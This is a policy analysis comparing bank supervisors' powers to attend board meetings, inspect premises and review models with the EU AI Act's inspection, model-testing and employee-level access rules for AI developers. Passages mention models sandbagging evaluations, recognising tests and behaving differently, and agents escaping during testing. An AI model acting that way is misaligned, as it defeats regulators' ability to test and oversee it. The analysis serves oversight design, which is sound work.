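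A bank supervisor can follow up a tip by questioning several people about the same subject, without revealing who provided the tip. The AI Office would usually have to follow up with a written request, which the company's lawyers would study closely. If officials asked for a memo that only three employees had seen, managers could guess who had talked. Officials could disguise the source by asking for every memo on model releases from the past six months, but they would then have more to read, and the company could argue more strongly that the request went beyond what was necessary.

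## Attending board meetings and inspecting premises

An official already inspecting a company's premises can follow up a tip by reading widely, without revealing what she is looking for. Bank supervisors routinely work inside banks. In some countries they have a legal right to attend meetings, and elsewhere they attend mainly because banks rarely refuse. The AI Act lets officials enter some of a developer's offices to inspect its AI systems but not the underlying models, and it gives them no right to attend meetings.

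### Which supervisors have a right to attend

Section 44 of Germany's Banking Act requires banks to admit BaFin representatives to shareholder and supervisory board meetings and let them speak. BaFin can also make a bank call such a meeting and put a subject on the agenda, so it could force a supervisory board to discuss a risk the board had been avoiding. These powers do not cover ordinary meetings of the management board, the executives who run the bank.

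BaFin can send someone to those meetings by appointing a special representative under section 45c. According to the Bundesbank's 2014 English translation of the act, the representative may attend meetings of all the bank's governing bodies in an advisory role, enter its premises and inspect its books, and must report any findings to BaFin. But BaFin can also have the representative take over from managers it considers unfit, so an appointment is a serious intervention and a poor way to learn about a healthy bank.

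Irish law is broader. Section 29 of the *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013* (2013), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, lets an authorised officer attend "any meeting relating to" a regulated firm's business, including board meetings, risk committee meetings and weekly meetings of product managers. The officer only has to consider attendance necessary to help the central bank do its work.

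The difference would matter at an AI developer, where executives may decide on a release before the board hears about it. The Irish right would let an official attend the meeting where the executives made that decision, while under the German right she might only see the directors being told weeks later.

Dutch law does not specifically mention board meetings, but the central bank can rely on the duty to cooperate in the General Administrative Law Act to attend them. The Act also lets supervisors enter any place, though they need the occupant's consent to enter a home. A board could argue that it is unreasonable to make directors hold a confidential discussion in front of officials, but few boards would want to raise this objection at the start of an assessment of their culture.

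The European Central Bank (ECB) attends banks' board meetings without an express right to do so, and its founding regulation does not mention attendance. Speaking as vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, Elderson (2023) defended the practice in *Treading softly yet boldly* by citing the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which requires supervisors to review a bank's corporate culture and its directors' ability to do their jobs. The directive therefore requires the ECB to judge how a board works, but gives it no express right to attend meetings. If a bank refused to admit the ECB, the ECB could instruct a national supervisor to use any right of attendance in its own law. This would work for a German supervisory board or an Irish bank.

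The US statute on examining national banks does not mention meetings. Examiners usually meet the board to present their findings, and they may sit in on committees by arrangement with the bank. British law also gives regulators no express right to attend meetings. Banks in both countries have good reason to let supervisors attend, because the same officials rate them or decide how much capital they must hold.

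### What minutes leave out

Suppose a developer's head of safety tells the board that a new model behaved deceptively in two tests. The product chief interrupts to say the tests were artificial. The chair asks whether this will affect the launch date, somebody says no, and the meeting moves on after three minutes. Two directors look worried but say nothing. The minutes record only that the board "received an update on safety testing and noted the results."

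The minutes are accurate, but an official who attended the meeting would know much more. She would have seen who cut the presentation short and heard the chair ask only about timing. She would also know to interview the two directors who stayed silent. They may have trusted the product chief's explanation or learned not to contradict him, and she could ask them which while they still remembered the meeting.

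Elderson says the ECB's observers note which subjects cause tension, which ones the board neglects and who most influences decisions. The neglected subjects may be the most useful to an assessor of safety culture. Minutes list what a board discussed, so a reader can easily overlook a subject that never came up. An observer who has read the company's incident log will notice if the directors spend an hour on computing costs and never ask about the incidents.

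The ECB's experience suggests that such problems are common in banks. Elderson reported that observers often saw no sign of constructive challenge, sometimes because a dominant chief executive or chair discouraged it. In a July 2024 blog post, the ECB recalled that when it began supervising banks ten years earlier, some banks' board meetings had become a box-ticking exercise. Neither source gives figures, so it is unclear how many boards had these problems.

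A board meeting also shows only a small part of what happens in a company. It shows how directors respond to bad news, but not how much of it managers softened or withheld beforehand. The official in the example would not learn that testers had found six worrying results and that their manager had removed four from the slides. To find that out, she would need to interview the testers or see their files.

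### Do boards behave differently when officials watch?

Board members probably behave differently when supervisors attend a meeting. A chair who has never invited questions may invite them, and colleagues may postpone a quarrel. Good behaviour in an observed meeting is therefore weak evidence that a board usually behaves well.

Watching a board meeting can give much stronger evidence that a board is weak than that it is strong, because directors who know that supervisors want to see challenge have good reason to ask a few hard questions for show. The ECB often sees no hard questions at all, which suggests that the directors either do not know how to challenge the chief executive or think it too risky even in front of a regulator.

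Another objection is that the real decision is made outside the meeting. A chief executive might phone each director the evening before, so that the observer sees only agreement. Such calls are not improper, and they may help a shy director speak more freely. But an observer who sees the board approve an 80-page proposal in four minutes can ask each director when they made up their mind. She can also compare the meeting with the minutes of earlier ones that no official attended. If the board asked 12 questions while she watched but usually asks one, her presence may have changed how it behaved, and its usual meetings may involve little scrutiny.

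More frequent visits might make directors relax, but they might also lead a board to move its frank discussions permanently to private calls, which would leave the regulator worse informed and the board worse run. The ECB has avoided this by attending only occasionally. Danièle Nouy, then its top supervisor, said that officials might attend all or part of a meeting "from time to time", either to observe or to present their own concerns, as Koranyi reported in *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns* (2016). Elderson said that the ECB had never sought regular participation or tried to influence boards' decisions.

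Banks worry instead that a supervisor in the room will end up steering them. A silent supervisor is just as much of a problem, because if an official says nothing while a board approves a dangerous launch, the company may later say that the regulator knew and did not object. The Irish statute therefore provides that an officer's attendance does not limit the powers of the officer or the central bank in any circumstances. Any law that let officials attend a developer's release meetings would need a similar clause, because an official may have no time to check anything at the meeting, and the launch can go wrong within days.

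### How an ECB inspection works

An inspection takes longer than a board meeting and goes much deeper into a company. The ECB can inspect any bank it supervises directly. Under Article 12 of its regulation, it needs a formal decision but not a suspected breach. Many inspections are part of a yearly programme. The ECB's guide to inspections (2018) describes them as in-depth investigations of risk, risk controls and governance, with the scope, timeline and resources fixed in advance.

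The inspectors work separately from the bank's day-to-day supervisors. The ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the head of mission, who leads the team, is independent of those supervisors. This brings a fresh view of the bank. The regular supervisors may have got used to a chief risk officer's evasive answers, or may be embarrassed to find a problem that they missed for years.

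Before inspecting a bank, the ECB notifies the national supervisor. It usually warns the bank too and sends a list of documents to prepare, but it may arrive unannounced if a warning would undermine the inspection. The inspection team then holds an opening meeting with managers to explain what it will examine.

During the fieldwork, inspectors can enter the bank's business premises, where they have the same powers over records and staff as in an Article 11 investigation. They choose which files to sample, and they do walk-throughs, following one transaction or process from beginning to end with the people who handle it.

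A walk-through would be particularly useful at an AI developer. Suppose a company commits in its framework that no model can launch until the safety team approves it in the release software. If asked in writing, the company could send the policy and a screenshot of the approval page. An inspector would ask an engineer to open the software and show how a launch works. She might discover that a product manager can also tick the safety team's box, and find in the log that product managers did so for four of the last ten launches. She could then immediately ask the engineer whether anyone had objected.

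If a bank resists, the national supervisor must help the inspectors, if necessary by sealing premises or records. Some countries require a court's permission for this. Under Article 13, the judge checks that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

At the end of the inspection, the inspectors draft a report and discuss it with the bank, which can comment on the findings. The regular supervisors then tell the bank what it must fix and check whether it does. If a company accepts a finding but makes the same mistake a year later, the supervisors have further evidence about its culture.

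An inspection still has weaknesses as a test of culture. With several weeks' notice, managers can rehearse staff and finish overdue paperwork. An unannounced visit avoids this, but frightened employees tend to be less forthcoming, so it suits searching for records better than asking how people treat one another. The fixed scope can also limit what inspectors learn, since a team sent to examine cybersecurity may come across a demoralised safety team and have no mandate to find out why.

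### Examiners stationed at large banks

US agencies have gone further by basing examiners at the largest banks. An ECB inspection team leaves when it finishes its work, but a stationed examiner sees the same people every week, so she does not have to guess which week will be revealing. She knows which executive becomes evasive near the end of a quarter, and notices when a respected risk manager stops coming to a meeting.

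The benefits depend on where examiners work. In the London Whale affair of 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made largely from London. US agencies had dozens of examiners at the bank, but none in the London office where the traders worked. Similarly, an official who sat with an AI developer's policy team would get a good impression of the company but learn little about its safety testing.

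People who work next to a company's staff for years may also start to see things the company's way. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its own failings before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up internally. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings. In recordings that ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014, her colleagues worry after a meeting with the bank about seeming too confrontational. Segarra said that the New York Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. It denied this, and she lost her lawsuit.

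Segarra's recordings cover a few months at one bank, so they cannot show how stationed examiners usually behave. Agencies can reduce the danger by rotating examiners between companies and by having people outside the team review their conclusions, much as the ECB does with an independent head of mission. But with rotation, each new examiner has to learn who is who and how the company works. This would be especially difficult in AI because few officials understand frontier development well, and developers can offer those officials far higher pay. No AI law stations officials at a developer, although some outside evaluators now work inside developers by contract.

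### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not let officials enter a developer's premises or attend its meetings. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both let the Commission inspect companies' premises, so EU lawmakers had already recognised that it might need this power in technology cases. Officials investigating whether a frontier model might help somebody build a weapon cannot inspect the developer's offices, as they could if they were investigating a social media platform's algorithm.

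Product safety law provides a separate route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, gives national authorities powers to keep dangerous goods such as faulty toys and machinery off the market. Article 14 requires countries to give these authorities the power to inspect without notice and to enter a company's business premises. Article 75 of the original AI Act gave the AI Office the same powers over an AI system if one provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example.

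The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this route to whole corporate groups, so a developer cannot avoid it by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The AI Office also gained responsibility for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new enforcement powers.

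Besides questioning staff, inspectors acting under Article 75a can enter business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance, which would stop it from deleting relevant chat messages once officials started looking into it. Article 91, which covers models, includes no power to order retention.

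The AI Office may inspect before it opens an investigation, so Article 75a does not expressly require it to suspect an infringement. On paper, this lets the office make routine visits, as a bank supervisor does. But if national law requires a court to authorise the inspection, the judge may ask what grounds the office has for suspecting an infringement. The ECB's regulation has almost the same wording, but banks are used to inspections and have little to gain by making the ECB go to court. A developer facing its first inspection might well insist that the office get a court's authorisation.

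| Regime | Attending meetings | Entering premises |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Right to attend and speak at supervisory board and shareholder meetings | Yes, without a special reason |
| Ireland | Right to attend any meeting about the firm's business | Yes |
| Netherlands | No specific right; general duty to cooperate | Yes, except homes without consent |
| ECB | Established practice, with no express right | Yes, after a formal decision |
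| US national banks | By arrangement with the bank | Yes, as part of an examination |
| AI Act, models | No right | No power |
| AI Act, systems | No right | Premises in the EU only |
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No right | No power |

### What inspectors could learn about safety culture

An inspection under Article 75a must help the AI Office supervise an AI system. The Act imposes much lighter duties on the provider of an ordinary chatbot than on providers of the most capable models. The chatbot's provider must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, mark synthetic content and avoid prohibited practices. It has more duties if the system counts as high-risk, as one that screens job applicants usually does. None of these duties would justify searching an office for emails about whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

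But some duties on systems do lead to questions about culture. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to general image generators as well as those designed for this purpose. A provider breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The safeguards must also address observed or reported misuse.

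Suppose inspectors visit a developer's Paris office to check an image generator. They find that three employees warned that users could easily get round the filter, and that the product lead told them to raise it again after the launch. The warnings are plainly relevant to compliance because they show that the misuse was foreseeable and that staff had reported it. The product lead's reply also shows how a manager treated staff who raised problems before a deadline. If the same manager decides when the company releases its frontier models, the AI Office would have good reason to send the company a precise request under Article 91.

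This would be an indirect way to study a company's safety culture, and it depends on someone first finding a problem with a product. Work on unreleased models would be even harder to reach, because the Act excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market.

### Boardrooms and offices outside the EU

Article 75a does not entitle inspectors to attend board meetings. If directors were meeting on the premises during an inspection, inspectors could enter the building and ask for board papers relevant to the inspection, but they could not insist on sitting in on the meeting. The Market Surveillance Regulation does not include a right to attend either, so the AI Office could not rely on that instead. A developer's board could invite officials, as banks sometimes do, but this seems unlikely while the AI Office is considering a fine.

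Location is a greater obstacle. The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke, but inspectors can enter only premises "located in the Union". Although the Market Surveillance Regulation's power of entry contains no such phrase, the AI Office cannot rely on it, because the recitals to the 2026 amendments forbid the office to use a general power to get round the limits of a more specific one. In any case, an EU official has no authority to enter an office in a country outside the EU without that country's consent.

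Inspectors therefore cannot enter the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, or of Google DeepMind in London. Mistral is based in Paris, so inspectors could enter its research offices as well as its commercial ones. The power thus applies most fully to Mistral, whose models are less capable than the leading American ones.

The American developers' EU offices could still be useful to inspectors because an engineer in Dublin may use the same chat channels and document system as her colleagues in San Francisco. Article 75a lets inspectors examine relevant records in any medium and permits remote inspections. EU competition inspectors already examine data that employees can access from the office under inspection, including data in the cloud, and the AI Office could argue for the same approach. A developer might object that records on an American server are outside the EU, or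 it might restrict what its European staff can see. No court has ruled on whether inspectors can examine such records under the AI Act.

To inspect a bank's operations in another country, the ECB makes arrangements with the supervisor there. The AI Office would need an American partner willing to make similar arrangements, and the White House's objection to British testing of American models suggests one would be hard to find. California would be the obvious candidate because so many developers have their headquarters there, but its AI law does not authorize state officials to enter their premises.

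## Testing models and gaining access to internal systems

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office make a developer open its model to testing by officials in Brussels, even if the developer is in San Francisco, where the Office cannot send inspectors. Rules in force since August 2026 let officials demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and the same levels of access as the developer's own employees. No other power in the Act gives officials as much access to a frontier model. The wording makes it hard to argue that the power also covers internal messages and launch decisions, which would make it very useful for assessing a developer's culture.

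### Article 92 step by step

Article 92 allows evaluations for two purposes. The first is to check whether a provider is meeting its duties under the Act, but only if the information gathered through Article 91 is insufficient. Officials therefore have to send a written request first and be able to explain what the answers did not resolve. If the provider answers fully, a compliance evaluation can be hard to justify.

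The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, which the AI Office can do only for models in the systemic-risk category. It does not have to send a request first or suspect a breach. Article 92 mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a trigger, but introduces it with "in particular", so the office can act without one. With enough staff, the AI Office could use this power to test every leading model once a year, much as bank examiners visit banks.

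Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the EU's member states. The Board has no veto, and Article 92 sets no deadline for its advice.

The AI Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This would help officials learn which versions of a model exist and how the provider tests them, so that they do not demand the wrong thing.

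To gain access to a model, the Commission must send the provider a request that gives its reasons and includes much the same formal details as a request under Article 91. The provider must then grant access. The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use all these powers before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine.

The Act excludes research and development done before a model goes on the market, which could also prevent officials from testing unreleased models. This is when people argue about whether a model is safe enough to launch, so officials may be able to test it only after the company has decided.

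### What the implementing regulation adds

Article 92 provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send prompts to a model and receive its replies, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. Under the regulation, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while officials interact with it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

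An official with only API access sees roughly what a customer sees. With the model's weights, she could retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then test what it can do. With access to the hosting infrastructure, she could check whether the company's monitoring software covers all of the model's traffic.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, gives an example of what shallow access can miss. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk argues that only access to the model's internal reasoning could have exposed any sandbagging.

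The regulation also addresses less obvious obstruction, such as slow access. If a company let officials send only ten prompts a minute, a test of 100,000 prompts would take almost a week. The Commission's decision can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

The most contentious rule lets the Commission require a company to disable any logging that could record what officials do with the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supports this because a company that could monitor the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that developers need logs for security and that Article 55 of the Act obliges them to protect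 their most capable models from attack.

Both concerns are reasonable. If a thief stole the login of an official who could copy a model's weights, the logs might be the only sign of it. A company could log who connected and how much data left its systems, but not the prompts or replies. The phrase "to the extent necessary" seems to allow this. CCIA Europe suggested something similar: a controlled environment for evaluations, with logging left on.

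### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the final text with the draft, as described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
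|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Included | Included |
| Logging of officials' activity | Commission may order the company to "disable and remove" it | Commission may order the company to disable it |
| Time to give access | In a timely and effective manner | Without undue delay, and by a deadline in the decision |
| Company's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
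| Access to a version without safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Minimum length of an evaluation | None | None |
| Duty to publish results | None | None |

Industry won some minor changes but did not get the employee-level clause removed. CCIA Europe called the clause a dangerous precedent that went far beyond comparable EU laws. It wanted officials to use APIs where possible and seek access to a model only as a last resort. It is fair to call a compliance evaluation a last resort, since Article 92 allows one only after written answers have proved insufficient, but the article sets no such condition for evaluations of systemic risks.

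The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This resembles a proposal by AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. According to PPC Land, the association wanted to replace the employee-level clause with a requirement that access be "necessary and proportionate" to those objectives. The Commission also kept the employee-level clause.

The Future of Life Institute had welcomed the broad access but wanted more. Uuk recommended that officials be able to test a model with and without its safeguards, because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that somebody might later unlock. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. Officials could probably ask for one as a necessary element of the model, but a company might reply that an earlier version is a different model. They could probably also try to remove the safeguards themselves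 if they had the weights.

Uuk also asked for evaluations long enough to suit a model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings. The regulation requires neither. The Commission can still run a long evaluation, but the public may never learn that it took place.

### How the ECB investigates banks' models

Bank supervisors have long examined models whose owners benefit from a particular result. With the European Central Bank's permission, a bank may use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. A lower requirement saves the bank money, just as a reassuring test result lets an AI developer launch sooner.

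The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2017), a consultation draft of the guide it adopted in 2018, describes how officials check these models. An investigation usually starts when a bank applies to use a new model or change an existing one, but the ECB can also start one on its own initiative. Inspectors ask the bank to run the model under past and hypothetical market conditions, and check the data by repeating calculations. They also examine the methods, risk controls and governance behind the model, and can interview staff at any level. Under the guide, inspectors also consider the bank's risk culture when they assess its risks.

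Combining model tests with access to files and interviews lets inspectors trace a bad estimate to the people who produced it. Suppose a bank's model predicts very few mortgage defaults. Inspectors repeat the calculation and find that the bank left out the years of a housing crash. The bank's files show that an analyst objected and the head of lending overruled her, so the inspectors interview them both. The head of lending may have had a sound statistical reason. If he cannot give one, the inspectors have some evidence of how the bank treats inconvenient advice.

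The ECB's inspectors have less freedom than the AI Office to interfere with the systems they examine. They get read-only access to a bank's relevant computer systems and may not accept the right to change its documents or data, whereas officials testing an AI model may modify its state to see how it reacts. However, bank inspectors can learn far more than AI evaluators about the people and decisions around a system.

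Most investigations of bank models end in a binding decision. The ECB can withhold permission until the bank fixes a problem, bar it from using the model for certain loans, or adjust the model's results so that the bank must hold more capital. Poor model governance can therefore be expensive even if the model has not yet caused a loss.

Frontier developers do not need the AI Office's permission to use or release a model, so a poor evaluation has no automatic effect. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do this, it must make a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Evidence of a weak safety culture would rarely be enough.

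### Does employee-level access extend beyond the model?

An engineer at a frontier developer can usually open much more than the model, and may be able to read chat channels, incident records, safety reviews and the document in which managers approved a launch. If the Commission can demand the same access, its officials could browse these records without needing to know which memo to request. They would have much of what a bank inspector has, apart from the interviews.

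This reading has some support. The regulation refers to "internal access" without defining it, and its list of examples is open-ended. One purpose of an evaluation is to assess the provider's compliance, and nobody can judge from a model's answers alone whether a company assessed and mitigated its risks properly. Article 92 also requires the provider to "supply the information requested", a phrase wide enough to cover documents.

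The argument is strongest for companies that rely on the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's requirements on who manages systemic risk within a company. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official could use internal usage records, but not prompts to the model, to check whether safety testers received the computing power they needed.

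However, most of the wording favours a narrower reading. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the list in the regulation appears in an article about access to such models. That article also obliges the provider to open "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model" that officials need. A conversation between two managers about a model is not an element of the model. In this context, the levels of access granted to employees are the ways employees can use the model, such as seeing its unfiltered reasoning or switching off its safeguards.

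This reading fits the rest of the Act better. Article 91 already provides a power to demand documents, with its own conditions. The structured dialogue in Article 92 lets officials ask about internal procedures, which they would have less need to do if they could read the company's files. When lawmakers wanted inspectors of AI systems to examine business records, they said so expressly in Article 75a.

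CCIA Europe also pointed out that an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot extend the powers the law grants. So even if the Commission meant the clause to cover internal messages, the clause could do so only if Article 92 already allowed it.

The European Commission's later wording also slightly weakens the broad reading. In November 2026, its *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluators described these evaluators as having employee-like access to a provider's "internal models, systems, staff and documentation". The implementing regulation's list of possible types of access includes neither staff nor documentation. A workshop notice has no legal force, but this one suggests that the Commission lists staff and documentation separately when it means to include them.

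The broad reading could also discourage developers from sharing information internally. AI & Partners complained that employee-level access is a "provider-dependent standard", since each company decides what its employees can see. A developer would have to show officials its safety reviews if every engineer could read them, but could avoid this by limiting them to a few executives. Lawyers might then advise more open companies to restrict access, which would make it harder for staff to spot a bad decision.

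The narrow reading is therefore more likely to prevail for chat messages and launch papers. Notes kept with source code are harder to classify. Developers keep their code in systems that record who changed it, when and often why. If an engineer made a safety test easier and noted that this would "get us through launch review", the note would be stored with the code that officials had asked for. A company would have trouble arguing that access to source code excludes the comments in it. Logs of earlier test runs are also borderline, because officials may need them to repeat a test.

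No court has ruled on any of this. If a developer challenged an access decision, the EU's courts might have to decide whether employee-level access goes beyond the model and, if so, whether Article 92 permits that. They could also ask whether officials needed the particular records for their stated purpose. The AI Office can avoid most of this risk by sending an Article 91 request for the documents alongside its decision on access to the model. But it would then have to specify what it wanted, so it would lose the main advantage of browsing.

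### A test result that officials cannot reproduce

Testing can still produce evidence about culture without access to messages. Suppose a developer gives its model 50 tasks that would help somebody make a biological weapon. It reports that the model completed six, or 12%, and launches the model because its safety framework sets the limit at 20%. The AI Office repeats the test and the model completes 16, or 32%.

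The difference may have an innocent explanation. The developer may have given the model one attempt at each task and the officials three. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 32% of the time, which would account for the whole difference. The officials might have tested a later version. The model might also have recognised one of the tests and behaved differently, a possibility Uuk says evaluators need to allow for.

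With the right model version and the original test code and settings, officials could rule out most of these explanations. If they still got 32%, they would have good reason to think the published score was wrong. They would also know that the company had relied on that score to justify a launch without making sure anyone could reproduce it. That would be evidence of carelessness, although one bad result might be a single engineer's mistake.

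A pattern of errors favouring the company would be more worrying. If officials found six faulty results and all six made the model look safer, carelessness would be a poor explanation, because careless errors should sometimes make a model look more dangerous. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six favouring the company would be 1 in 64.

Even when officials find a pattern, they cannot tell from it why it arose. A manager may have pressed testers for lower scores, or testers may have stopped looking for mistakes whenever a result was welcome, without being asked to. Someone may have objected and been ignored or persuaded. The first case would call for changes among managers and the second for better checking, but the model would behave identically in both. An ECB inspector could ask the people who ran the tests what happened, whereas the AI Office would have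 to request their records and ask the company for a written explanation.

Reproducing a company's test result would show that the company reported the test accurately, but the company might have chosen an easy test or ignored a worrying result on another one.

### Whether an evaluation has begun

The Commission had not publicly begun any Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. The Next Web reported the Commission's statement that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that officials had not demanded access to either company's models in response to the summer's incidents. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because the Commission does not have to announce an evaluation.

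If the AI Office finds the two companies' answers insufficient, it will have grounds for a compliance evaluation. It could also begin an evaluation of systemic risks without waiting. The exclusion for research models could be an obstacle to either evaluation, because the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to The Next Web. That argument might support a fine but would not necessarily let officials test a model that a company had never released.

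## Reviews by outside experts and embedded evaluators

A regulator that lacks the staff or knowledge to examine a company can send outside experts instead. British regulators have long done this with banks, at the banks' expense. The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate AI models, and Illinois will require developers to undergo outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators inside access by contract, and some of these evaluators can see things that no AI law would clearly entitle an official to see.

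### Skilled person reviews in the UK

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority obtain a report on a firm from a "skilled person", often a consultancy or an accountancy firm. The report can cover anything on which the regulator could demand information under section 165. The regulator can appoint the skilled person itself or require the firm to appoint one the regulator has nominated or approved. The firm normally pays either way.

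The firm must give the reviewer all the help the reviewer reasonably requires. The same duty applies to anyone who has provided services to the firm on the subject of the review, such as a contractor that tested its software. A court can enforce this duty. Reviewers commonly interview staff, and a bank that kept a risk officer away from the reviewer would have to justify this to its regulator.

The two regulators together commission dozens of these reviews in a typical year, and some have dealt with culture. The best known concerns the Global Restructuring Group, a unit of Royal Bank of Scotland that handled struggling business customers. The consultancy Promontory reviewed it for the Financial Conduct Authority and found that it had often treated customers inappropriately. Promontory found broken procedures, but it also attributed the treatment partly to the unit's focus on raising prices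 and reducing debt, with too little thought for whether customers' businesses could survive. The regulator published only summaries, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018.

A reviewer who depends on banks for work may be reluctant to offend them. In 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services found that Promontory, a consultancy, had softened reports about Standard Chartered, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory paid $15 million to settle. Standard Chartered had hired Promontory itself, whereas a British regulator controls the choice of a skilled person and can speak to the reviewer directly. This reduces the risk, but a consultancy may still hope to win other work from the bank.

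### Experts appointed by the Commission

Article 92(2) of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments, and each expert must declare their interests.

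The regulation requires the Commission to consider these facts, but does not say that a recent contract automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is useful because many people who know frontier models well have worked with the companies that build them. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It accepts no funding from AI companies and has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, but it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models. The Commission could reasonably decide for or against asking METR to evaluate Anthropic's Claude.

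The Commission can find experts through an open call and keep a standing list, which would let it appoint someone quickly after an incident. It can also choose members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement procedures. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security.

A developer can object to an expert, but its objections can end the appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. A developer would therefore find it hard to remove an expert just for being too critical. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

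These experts can examine a model, but the Commission cannot authorise them to conduct interviews because it has no power to do so itself. By contrast, a skilled person who found that an employee of a British bank had altered a test could ask to meet that employee.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 2028. An annual schedule helps auditors study culture because they will see each developer in years when nothing has gone wrong and can compare one year's answers with the next.

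A compliance audit depends heavily on what the company has promised. If its framework does not mention how staff can object to a release, an auditor has much less reason to ask about it.

SB 315 does not let officials summon a developer's staff, and a private auditor cannot compel them to talk either. Auditors would probably interview some employees anyway, since it is hard to check a procedure without asking the people who use it. But the developer could try to limit these interviews to its compliance staff.

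### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has given one group of outsiders much broader access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see this information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

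The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, on narrower terms.

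METR was already working inside Anthropic when it made the announcement. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

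METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

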